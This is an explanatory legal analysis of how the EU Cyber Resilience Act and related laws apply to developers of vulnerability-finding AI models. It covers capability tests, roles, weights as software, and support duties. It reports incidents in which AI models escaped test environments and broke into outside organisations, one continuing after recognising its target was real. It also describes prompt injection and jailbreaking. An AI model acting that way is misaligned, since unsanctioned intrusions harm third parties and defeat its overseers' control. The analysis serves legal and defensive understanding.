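# Software product security laws and the developers of vulnerability-finding AI models

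## The models, the laws and four test cases

Software product security laws require companies that make software, or devices containing it, to make their products hard to break into and to repair them when someone finds a way in. Legislators wrote most of these laws with firms that sell products such as routers, operating systems or accounting programs in mind, and AI developers differ from those firms. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in the United States, now train models that can search other people's software for flaws and that write a great deal of new software, which has flaws of its own. Whether the laws place duties on these developers, or only on the firms that build the models into products and the organisations that use them, depends on how each law defines words like "product", "vulnerability" and "defect", and on who did what with the model.

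### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can use. Most begin as ordinary programming mistakes. For example, an office router's login page might let in anyone who leaves one field blank. An exploit is the code or method that uses the weakness, and writing a reliable one can take more skill than finding the mistake. The maker can fix the weakness with a patch, a corrected piece of software that protects only the customers who install it.

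A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to work on it. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for flaws "previously unknown to the software's developers", which excludes flaws the maker knows about but has not fixed. The difference matters in law because some duties start only when the manufacturer learns of the flaw.

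Researchers who find flaws in other companies' products usually practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix, commonly ninety days, before publishing. Publishing too early shows attackers how to exploit the flaw, but customers who are never told about it have little reason to install the patch quickly.

Even when everyone behaves well, attackers can exploit a flaw in the time between a patch's release and its installation. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, in *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity*, a client briefing from the law firm Skadden, expect that weekly or monthly patching schedules will no longer be enough. The European Commission, in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wrote that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws more than their repair, which favours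 attackers.

### What the models can do

In early April 2026, Anthropic's newest generally available model was Claude Opus 4.6. It had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026). That month, Anthropic announced that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands within a few weeks. Many were critical, and they were found in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write exploits for them. Anthropic did not release it generally, but gave early access to a coalition of more than 40 technology firms so that they could repair their products first.

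Finding single flaws is a narrower skill than breaking into a network, where an attacker has to keep track of the attack while moving from one machine to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the broader skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI concluded at the time that the model could attack networks of that sort once it had initial access, but that the ranges lacked security features that real organisations have.

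AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched in July, failed every attempt. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

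AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore measure what the models can do, and a member of the public who wanted the same help would first have to get past the safeguards.

Results are more mixed on real products, which are a harder test than simulated networks. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with challenges in four grades of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade.

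OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in November, and AISI said that the Zero Energy results support the rating.

Models' hacking abilities are also improving faster. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tracked the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two models released after that, including Mythos Preview, beat both trends. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best hosted models, which stay on the provider's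 servers. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber skills. AISI has since found a narrower gap, though it would not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. Once someone has downloaded a model, its provider can no longer monitor their use or cut them off, so a law that relies on the provider's supervision is much less effective.

### Provider, integrator, deployer

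A model provider trains a model and offers it to others. An integrator builds someone else's model, or code written by it, into its own product. For example, a software firm might put a chatbot in its accounting program. A deployer uses a model or an AI product in its own work, as a hospital does when it checks its network with an AI scanner.

A single company can hold all of these roles. Anthropic is a provider because it trains Claude and sells access to it. It also does an integrator's work, though with its own model, by building Claude into Claude Code, a programming tool it sells under its own name. When its staff used Mythos Preview to examine other companies' operating systems and browsers, Anthropic was a deployer as well. So there is often no single answer to whether a law covers Anthropic. A law may cover Claude Code but not the model alone, or Anthropic's own use of the model but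 not its sale of access.

### Secure products and dangerous ones

A model that can hack raises two security questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model itself is secure, for example whether an intruder could steal customers' conversations or trick the model into revealing a password. The second is whether people can use the model, however secure it is, to damage someone else's security. Zero Energy is evidence about the second question and has no bearing on how well OpenAI guards its own service.

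Most product security law concerns whether the product is secure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as Simon and colleagues summarise it, requires the products it covers to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and requires security updates without delay when new ones are found. The EU's NIS2 Directive obliges organisations in critical sectors to protect their own systems. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, has long treated a company's failure to take reasonable security measures as an unfair or deceptive practice. All of these make a company responsible for its own product or network. The European Commission's plan divides EU law in much the same way, with the Cyber Resilience Act covering the security of products and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covering risks that include the misuse of powerful models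 in cyberattacks.

Models that can attack may still change what the older laws require. Simon and colleagues expect regulators and plaintiffs to judge "reasonable security" against current threats, which now include attackers using AI. If they are right, each new model of this kind raises the standard for hospitals, retailers and router makers, while the provider that released it may have no additional legal duties.

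### Four cases

In the scanning case, a security consultant asks a hosted model to examine a router's software, and the model finds a zero-day. The router's maker has no contract with the consultant or the model provider and doesn't know about the search. The provider's servers may now hold a record of the finding. It is unclear whether this means the provider "knows" about the flaw, and whether anyone has to tell the maker. The provider is in a different position when it runs the search itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because its own staff then read the results.

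In the coding case, a software company has a model write part of its product. The code contains an exploitable flaw, the company ships it, and months later someone uses the flaw against the company's customers. The flaw is in an ordinary product of the kind that product security laws were written for, but it is unclear how much of the responsibility falls on the model's provider. AI-written code is not necessarily worse than human code, and Anthropic argues that models like Mythos Preview will help produce new software with far fewer security bugs.

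In the misuse case, a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital and lock its patient records. The criminal might be a paying customer of a hosted service who has talked the model past its safeguards, or might be running an open-weight model at home. Either way the criminal has broken the law, but may be out of reach in another country. Attention then turns to the model provider, the maker of the product the attacker got in through, and the hospital, which had duties to protect itself. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

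In the escape case, a provider tests how well its model can hack, and the model gets out of the test and breaks into an unrelated company. This has already happened more than once. OpenAI disclosed one such incident on 21 July 2026. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI's models, while still trying to solve the test, got from a restricted testing environment to the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

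The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents, the earliest in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner for these tests. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest of the three stopped when it realised this. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. Anthropic mainly blames how it and Irregular ran the tests. If a court agreed, the fault would lie more in a company's conduct than in a model's design.

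An escape can happen when the deployer is not the model's provider. AISI, a government body, was the deployer when it tested several models on one hacking challenge. Its *Incident Report* of 4 August describes how agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

Product law in particular is hard to apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents because no customer took part, the provider was its own deployer, and some of the models had never gone on sale. The European Commission has sent both companies requests for information and was still assessing their replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

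### Which laws apply, and when

Some of the relevant texts already bind companies, some will bind them later, and a few are only advice. US liability law has no single start date, because courts mostly apply long-standing state law case by case.

| Date | Text | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Secure-by-design guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | No |
| 17 October 2024 | NIS2 Directive: deadline for EU member states to write it into national law | Yes, through national laws, which the Commission was still urging states to complete in July 2026 |
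| June 2026 | US executive order on federal review of the most powerful models before release | No, by its own terms |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Last quarter of 2026 (planned) | European Blueprint on who should get access to models with advanced cyber skills | No |
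| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date | Yes, through national laws |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act in full | Yes |

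## When an AI model is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on the manufacturers of "products with digital elements", its term for the hardware and software it covers. A model provider has those duties only if it supplies such a product and markets it under its own name. The same model can qualify in one form and not in another, so whether a provider has these duties depends more on how it delivers the model than on how well the model can hack.

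On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the Act's definitions as the annex to communication C(2026) 5252. It has 84 pages, with 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a commentary by the German security firm SCHUTZWERK. The guidance is not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably look to it, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Sources differ on whether the guidance still needs formal adoption. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, adoption will follow once every language version exists, but according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), no further approval step remains. Neither source expects the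 wording to change.

The Commission has left the overlap between this Act and the AI Act to possible later guidance, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For now, whether an AI model is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on definitions that legislators wrote for software in general.

### The four conditions

A provider is a manufacturer under the Act if it develops a product or has it developed, markets it under its own name or trademark, and supplies it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The product must be software or hardware whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network.

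The Act defines software as "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer ...". According to the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), published for comment in March, computer code generally means either machine code, the binary instructions that a processor executes, or source code, the instructions that people write in a programming language. The final guidance keeps both kinds, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. An ordinary program easily meets the definition. It is less clear whether a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, also meet it, and this question arises mainly when a provider gives the weights to someone else.

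A data connection exists when a sender deliberately encodes information in binary form and a receiver can decode it. A switch that only turns a current on and off does not create one. The connection can be indirect, and a foreseeable one is enough, so a program that works offline still qualifies if its users are likely to link it to other devices or software. Chat apps and coding agents exchange data constantly, and hardly any AI product will fall outside the Act for lack of a data connection.

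Supply can be commercial even when the customer pays nothing. The Commission looks at the business context case by case, including how regularly the supplier provides the product and what the supplier intends. Charging a price is the clearest sign of commercial supply. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) lists others in recital 15, which is explanatory text and not a binding article. They include offering software as a platform for selling other services, and requiring users to provide personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free chat app whose maker uses it to sell subscriptions is therefore supplied commercially.

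A manufacturer can be based outside the EU. If a firm established in the EU imports an American company's product and supplies it there, the firm has its own duties as an importer, but the American company is still the manufacturer. Being based in the United States therefore gives Anthropic and OpenAI no advantage under the Act.

### Installed software and remote services

The Commission's most important clarification for AI developers concerns where software runs. According to the summary of the final guidance in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act applies to software that users obtain and run on a system on their own side. Software that runs elsewhere and that users only access over a network is not a product with digital elements. For example, the Act covers an app installed on a phone or a browser extension, but not a web application that people open only in a browser.

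The final version is much clearer than the March draft, in which the Commission wrote of making software available "for download or remote access" as though both created a new copy for the user. That wording gave some support to the idea that a web service could itself be a product. The final version also fits recital 12 of the Act, which leaves cloud services in general to the NIS2 Directive.

Whether the Act treats a software provider as a manufacturer does not depend on how dangerous the software is to third parties. An AI provider can sell one of the most capable hacking models in the world to millions of people through a website without becoming a manufacturer, while a hobbyist who sells a photo app that connects to a network becomes one.

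The one exception is that a web application or other remote service comes under the Act if it supports a product's functionality, and the Act has a separate test for that.

### When a server becomes part of a product

A product with digital elements includes its "remote data processing solutions". Server-side software belongs to the product under this heading if three conditions hold:

- The processing happens at a distance from the product, typically outside the user's own environment.
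- Without the processing, the product could not perform one of its functions.
- The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

In its draft, the Commission interprets functions broadly, including logging in, synchronising files and receiving updates as well as the things a customer buys the product for. A remote function counts even when the user could do the same thing by hand, as with a lamp that has both an app and a switch. Collecting usage data purely for statistics does not count, because the product works without it.

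The condition on who develops the software is stricter. Software that a supplier builds solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications, falls under the manufacturer's responsibility. The European Commission adds in the draft that the manufacturer owns such software instead of licensing it. A standard service that the supplier sells to everyone does not fall under the manufacturer's responsibility, even if the supplier adapts it slightly. A manufacturer's own program is part of its product regardless of who operates the servers, but rented cloud machines that run the program are not.

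The Commission illustrates the test with a bank's phone app. When a customer makes a transfer, the app sends the request to software that the bank wrote and that runs on the bank's servers. That software is part of the product. The bank's account system and ledger, which record the transaction, run separately. The Commission excludes them from the product because it considers that they do not interact directly with the app, though the bank must still protect the app against a compromised ledger. The app also contains a customer support chat that another company developed and runs. The chat performs one of the app's functions, but the bank did not design it, so the bank must treat it like a component bought from a supplier.

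Bought-in storage is treated the same way. In an example about an e-reader, the maker of the reading software keeps customers' books on a general-purpose storage service that another firm offers to anyone. The software cannot do its job without the storage, but the storage isn't part of the product because the e-reader's maker did not develop it.

The Commission's closest example to an AI system is an industrial robot. The robot's cameras send images to a remote service that its manufacturer designed. The service locates a part and sends back commands to pick it up. The Commission counts the service as part of the robot. All of these examples are still in the final guidance, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

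### One model, five channels

A provider can deliver the same model in several ways, and the answer changes with each.

| How the model reaches people | Is the provider a manufacturer? | How sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser or programming interface only | No | High |
| The provider's own installed agent or app, calling its hosted model | Yes, of the app, and the hosted model is probably part of it | Very high for the app, fairly high for the model |
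| Another company's product, calling the hosted model | No, the other company is | High |
| Open weights, for a price | Yes, if the release counts as software | Fairly high for a runnable package, low for bare weights |
| Open weights, free, on full open-source terms | No, but it may be an "open-source software steward" | Moderate |
| Open weights, free, on restricted terms | Probably, if the release counts as software | Low |
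| Used only inside the lab | No | Very high |

#### Browser or programming interface

A hosted model is a clear example of software that runs remotely, whether customers reach it through a web page or through a programming interface, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. In the scanning case, where a consultant asks a hosted model to examine a router, the model's provider is not a manufacturer if the consultant works in a browser. The router's maker is a manufacturer with respect to the router.

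It is less clear how the Act treats client libraries, the small packages that providers often publish so that programmers can call a model from their own programs. A client library runs on the customer's side, so it is installed software, and its source code is usually open. Two examples in the March draft support opposite conclusions. A free, open-source VPN app (a tool for private internet connections) is a commercial product if users can pay through it for extra servers. But a company that sells an operating system and also publishes free libraries to help people use it is not the manufacturer of those libraries, because it earns nothing from them. A client library for a paid model resembles both examples. If it is treated like the VPN app, the provider is a manufacturer, and the hosted model may also come into scope.

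#### The provider's own app or coding agent

That question is easier to examine with a full application such as Claude Code. Programmers install and run it on their own machines, where it reads and edits files. It meets all four conditions, and Anthropic is almost certainly its manufacturer. The same is true of a provider's desktop or phone chat app.

There is a strong case that the hosted model meets the remote processing test and is therefore also part of the product. A coding agent sends source code and instructions to the provider's servers, where the model decides what the agent does next. The agent is useless without the model, and the same company built both. Recital 11 gives the very similar example of a mobile app that needs an interface or database which the manufacturer provides through a service it developed. The same reasoning applies to the industrial robot, which sends camera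 images instead of source code.

Many such clients are free, but that does not exempt them from the Act, because supply free of charge still counts as supply and a client that exists to bring in subscribers is part of a business. Publishing the client's source code would not exempt it either, as the VPN example shows.

A provider's best counter-argument is to compare its model to the bank's ledger. The provider could place a thin layer of software between the app and the model, then argue that only this layer interacts directly with the app. The model behind it would be a general system that the company also runs for thousands of other customers, much as a ledger serves the whole bank. The provider could again cite recital 11, where the legislators wrote that they did not intend to regulate a manufacturer's whole network.

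This argument is weakened because the Commission's reason for leaving out the ledger does not apply well to an AI model. In the same draft, the Commission wrote that the Act's requirements should apply to the parts of a system that store or process data for the product's functions. A model that reads the user's code and writes the reply does that. Even the narrower definition that industry asked for would probably cover it. *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, proposes defining remote data processing as the processing of data that the product stores, collects or generates, and a coding agent collects the files that the model works on.

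The better reading is that an installed client, free or paid, brings its maker's hosted model into scope as part of that client. A provider could also argue that the model is a standard service open to everyone, like the storage in the e-reader example. But that storage is not part of the e-reader because a different company developed it, whereas here the app's manufacturer developed the model.

A provider that offers its model through an app becomes the manufacturer of the app, and the model counts only as the part of the app that runs on servers. The provider's duties concern the security of the app and those servers, starting with a risk assessment that must cover both. When a customer calls the same model through the programming interface, no product is involved. The Commission accepts that one remote service can support several products, and tells manufacturers to declare it in the documents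 for each, but none of its use cases involves a service that is part of a product for some customers and a standalone service for others.

#### Another company's product

The e-reader example applies almost unchanged when an integrator builds a call to someone else's hosted model into its own software. An accounting firm's program with a built-in chatbot is the firm's product. The chatbot performs one of the program's functions, but the firm did not develop the model, so the model is a bought-in service that the firm must check as it would a component. The model's provider has no duties under the Act towards the program's users.

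A custom model could change the analysis, although the same party would be responsible. If a provider built a model solely for an integrator, to the integrator's design, and the integrator then owned it, the model would become part of the integrator's product and the integrator would be directly responsible for its security. Most business arrangements fall well short of this. For example, a provider that trains its standard model a little further on a customer's documents is still licensing a slightly modified version of an existing service.

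The answer is different if the provider gives the integrator the model itself to run inside the integrator's product, because the Act covers components that a company supplies separately. In one of the draft's examples, a company licenses source code to a customer, who adapts it before use. The company is responsible for the code it delivered, and the customer for its changes. By analogy, a provider that sells a downloadable model to phone makers could be the manufacturer of that component, if what it sells is software.

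#### Are model weights computer code?

Taken literally, the definition seems to exclude weights. A weights file is a long list of numbers, which a separate program combines with the user's input through multiplications and additions. The processor executes that program's instructions, and the weights file contains none. Nobody writes the weights in a programming language, and no compiler translates them, so they are neither source code nor machine code as the Commission describes them. Recital 17 also refers to "software and data" when describing the benefits of sharing both openly, which suggests that the legislators did not think of data as a kind of software.

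The opposite case is that weights should count as computer code. The program that runs a model is often generic and can run many different models, and replacing the weights changes the system's behaviour as thoroughly as replacing one application with another. This makes the weights look like instructions in numerical form. The Commission was also dealing with a different problem when it explained computer code. It wanted to make clear that uncompiled source code counts, and it described what the term can "generally" mean. In recital 8, the legislators called for technology-neutral requirements. If weights fell outside the Act, it would cover the few thousand lines of code around them but not the part of an AI product that determines its behaviour.

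On the text alone, the literal reading of a bare weights file is more convincing. The functional argument is a good reason for legislators to extend the definition, but a company facing a fine could fairly reply that they have not done so. The dispute is narrower in practice because providers seldom release weights alone. They typically include configuration files and often code for loading and running the model. If a provider packages everything so that a user can install it and start asking questions, the package contains computer code, and the weights are part of a software product, as images and sound files are part of a video game.

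#### Open weights, free or paid

If an open-weight release counts as software, the Act's application also depends on whether the provider has placed it on the market. A provider that charges for the download has done so and is the manufacturer. A free release may benefit from the Act's treatment of free and open-source software, which is software whose source code is public and whose licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. If nobody makes money from supplying such software, the supply isn't commercial and the Act's full duties do not apply.

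Some open-weight models will fail this definition because their licences forbid certain uses or require very large companies to ask for permission. In the draft, the European Commission wrote that users must be able to use open-source software "without undue restriction". A ban on using the model for cyberattacks restricts use, though a provider could argue that the restriction is reasonable. If the provider lost that argument, the release would be ordinary software that a business supplies free of charge, and the provider would have all the duties of a manufacturer. A provider that attached no conditions to its licence would avoid this risk.

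It is also unclear what counts as a model's source code. It could be whatever the developer used to produce the weights, meaning the training program and perhaps the training data, which most open-weight providers do not publish. It could also be the weights themselves. The Commission requires public source code because people cannot practically modify or reuse software without it, but people can modify a model with only its weights, by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning). This second reading favours the provider, but it fits poorly with the words "source code" and requires the provider to accept that the weights are code.

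Many companies publish a model's weights for free and also sell access to a hosted version. The free release does not appear to be monetised, because people can run the downloaded model without buying the hosted version, and selling optional services such as training or support around free software does not make the supply commercial. Conditions on the download could change that. Some providers ask people for their name and contact details before they can download the files. Requiring personal data for reasons unrelated to security, compatibility or interoperability is a sign of commercial activity, and the Commission does not consider source code openly shared if its publisher attaches conditions to providing it.

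A company that publishes both a paid edition and a nearly identical free one is the manufacturer of the paid edition only. For the free edition, it can be an open-source software steward, a category the Act introduces. A steward is an organisation that systematically supports the development of open-source software meant for commercial use, and keeps it viable, without placing it on the market. Non-profit foundations can qualify, as can companies that publish software they also build into their own products.

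Stewards have much lighter duties. According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the Italian technology company noze, they must have a documented cybersecurity policy, handle and disclose vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot be fined under the Act. Their reporting duties grow with their involvement. A steward that only organises events and collects donations does not have to report exploited vulnerabilities. One that provides the developers' servers must report severe incidents affecting the software's security, and one that contributes its own engineers must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities that it learns of. A lab that keeps improving an open model it trained would be in the last group.

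The definition of a steward depends on sustained support. A lab that publishes a model and then abandons it may therefore be neither a manufacturer nor a steward, and have no duties. In a draft example about a free code library, the public repository that offers the library has no obligations either, and by analogy Hugging Face would have none for hosting a free model.

Someone who fine-tunes a model may also count as a manufacturer. In slides from July 2026, Garberding (2026) asked whether the model provider, the fine-tuner or the deployer should have to comply, and left the question open for discussion. The guidance partly answers it. Someone who substantially changes a product and supplies the result takes on a manufacturer's duties, though these may cover only the changed part if the rest is as secure as before. Someone who assembles components into a new product and markets it under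 their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. A start-up that fine-tunes a free model and sells an app built on it is therefore responsible for the app, whatever the status of the original model. Limiting the duties to the changed part would be little help to a fine-tuner, because fine-tuning usually changes numbers throughout the model.

#### Inside the lab

A model that never leaves the company that trained it is not a product, because the company does not supply it to anyone. The Commission also excludes a manufacturer's internal systems, such as the automated pipelines that build and test its code, and in the draft it also excludes security testing. Software that a public body develops or modifies exclusively for its own use is treated similarly, which would cover testing tools that AISI builds for itself.

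In the escape case, this means the Act did not apply to the more capable unreleased model that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that OpenAI named, was already on sale, but that does little to bring the test run under the Act, because the Act applies to what a company supplies to others and a test run on the company's own servers is not a supply.

Even a small group of customers can be a market, so a limited release may still fall under the Act. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of firms. If those firms count as a market, the model's status would depend on the channel used to supply it, as it does for any other model. Calling it a preview would not be enough to avoid the Act. Article 4(3) lets manufacturers supply unfinished software, such as a beta version, before it complies, but only for as long as they need to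 test it and gather feedback.

### Dates and fines

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. Their other duties, including meeting the security requirements, apply from 11 December 2027.

The reporting duty covers products that were already on the market, and it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. A provider with an installed coding agent on sale in the EU therefore has this duty today. According to SCHUTZWERK, the remaining rules apply to a product that reaches the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date.

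AI applications will probably not keep this protection for long. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. The Commission's draft gives the example of a dashboard that displays data from machines and is substantially modified when it gains the ability to control them. A chat app that gains the ability to run commands on its user's computer has changed in a similar way. Changing only the hosted model is harder to classify. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the test is the change's effect on risk, not its size, so a provider that foresaw more capable models in its original risk assessment would have a good argument that the new model is not a substantial modification.

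A manufacturer that breaches the security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to noze. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €600 million.

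## Whether skill at finding flaws counts as a weakness of the model

If a coding agent or a downloadable model falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, its provider will have all of a manufacturer's duties from December 2027. Nearly all of these duties concern how well the product resists attack. Whether any also limit what the product can do to other people's software depends on the Act's definitions and on a few provisions that protect people other than the user.

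### What a manufacturer has to do

The manufacturer must first assess the product's cybersecurity risks in light of its intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use, the environment in which it will run and how long people are likely to use it. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that does not state the Commission's official position, the threats to consider depend on the setting. A product for critical infrastructure may have to withstand state-backed hackers, while a consumer product usually faces lesser threats.

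The assessment determines which security properties the product needs. Part I of Annex I to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Act's official text, lists thirteen properties. The table groups most of them and gives examples of what the maker of a coding agent might do.

| Security property | Possible measure in a coding agent |
| --- | --- |
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at release | Fix known ways for outsiders to take over the agent |
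| Secure default settings | Ask the user before running risky commands |
| Security updates, automatic where appropriate | Update the installed program by default |
| Protection against unauthorised access | Require a login and report suspicious ones |
| Confidentiality and integrity of data and commands | Encrypt the user's code on its way to the server |
| Small attack surface and limited damage from incidents | Confine the agent to one folder |
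| Records of security-relevant activity, which the user can switch off | Log the files that the agent opens and changes |
| Little harm to the availability of other devices' services | Limit how fast the agent sends requests to other systems |

A manufacturer can leave out a property that does not apply to its product if it justifies this in writing. But it must meet all of Part II of the Annex, which covers handling vulnerabilities. It must list the product's main components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about the flaws it has fixed. It also needs a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and an address where people can report flaws.

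These duties last for the support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. AI providers replace their models much more often. Because the support period applies to the product, a provider could presumably retire a hosted model as long as it kept the app secure with a newer one. This is harder with downloadable models, because a manufacturer may stop patching an older version of its software after a substantial modification only if users can move to the latest version free of charge and without paying to adapt their equipment. If the newer model needs a more powerful computer, the provider must keep patching the old one.

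### How the Act defines vulnerability and risk

The European Union defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product with digital elements" that a cyber threat can exploit. The vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively in practical conditions. A cybersecurity risk is the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident, and the manufacturer has to consider how large the loss would be and how likely the incident is.

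A vulnerability must therefore be a flaw of the product, but the Act's definition of risk has no such limit. It relies on the word "incident", which the Act takes from the NIS2 Directive, where it means an event that compromises data or services on network and information systems, whoever owns them. The Act also defines a narrower term for incidents that affect the security of the product itself, but does not use it to define risk. A risk assessment could therefore include harm to people who do not use the product. The Act's definition of cybersecurity, which comes from the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, also includes protecting other people affected by cyber threats.

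The Act's stated aims support a narrower reading. Recital 1 lists two problems: products have widespread vulnerabilities and too few updates, and users lack the information to choose secure ones. Recital 50 describes the Act as addressing cybersecurity risks "in a targeted manner" and leaves other safety risks to other laws. These recitals do not settle what the definitions mean, and the answer differs between three kinds of harm that an AI product can do.

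### Hidden instructions that turn an agent against its user

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent reads the documentation of a public code library. An attacker has hidden a sentence there instructing the agent to send the programmer's passwords to an outside address, and the agent does so. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as the same kind of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's.

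This fits the definition of a vulnerability well. The weakness is in the product, an attacker exploits it, and the user loses confidential data. Annex I requires manufacturers to protect that data, and to protect commands against manipulation the user has not authorised. Recital 51 mentions "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, and adversarial attacks use inputs designed to make a model misbehave. The recital concerns AI systems the EU classes as high-risk, but it would be odd if the same weakness were a vulnerability in recruitment software and not in a coding agent.

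It is harder to say what the provider must do about prompt injection. Providers can make it less likely to succeed, but they have not eliminated it. If a general susceptibility to prompt injection counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, no coding agent that reads outside text could lawfully go on sale. Under a more workable reading, the ban would cover specific attacks that the provider knows work in practice, and the provider would have to reduce the risk from the general weakness, for example by restricting what the agent can access.

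Many agents also let users turn off approval prompts. European Commission staff accept that a manufacturer may let users lower a product's protection, provided it assesses the risk, takes measures against it and explains how to use the product securely. A provider can therefore offer an unsupervised mode and still comply, but it cannot simply blame the user for choosing that mode.

### A user who gets past the model's refusals

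The law is less clear on jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its refusals. In the misuse case, a criminal might persuade the model in a provider's installed agent to help break into a hospital. On the definition alone, there is a fair argument that this exploits a vulnerability, because the provider built the refusals as a safeguard and a malicious person used a weakness in the model to get past them. The definition does not require the victim to be the product's user or the attacker to be an outsider.

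But much of the Act assumes that the user is the person to protect. Annex I covers manipulation that the user has not authorised, and in a jailbreak the user is the one manipulating the product. Letting users switch off the activity log makes sense for their privacy, but it would be a strange rule if the log were meant to catch criminal users. Recital 51 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change an AI system's behaviour, and a paying customer is not obviously a third party. The European Commission's staff similarly class hacking one's own device for fun or for security research as misuse.

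The Act's main remedy, the security update, also works poorly against jailbreaks. Customers install security updates because they want the protection, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home will not install an update that restores its refusals. This objection is weaker for a hosted model, which the provider can change on its own servers.

Another problem with treating every jailbreak as a vulnerability is that the provider with the fewest safeguards would have the fewest vulnerabilities to fix, because a model that never refuses has no refusals to get past.

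If a user tricks the product into revealing another customer's conversations, the jailbreak exploits a vulnerability, because the product has failed to keep data confidential. The same is probably true if a provider reserves hacking help for customers it has vetted and someone else obtains it, because Annex I requires controls against unauthorised access. When an ordinary user gets an answer that the provider wanted the model to refuse, the better reading is that the Act does not treat this as a vulnerability, but a national authority could rely on the broad definition to reach the opposite result.

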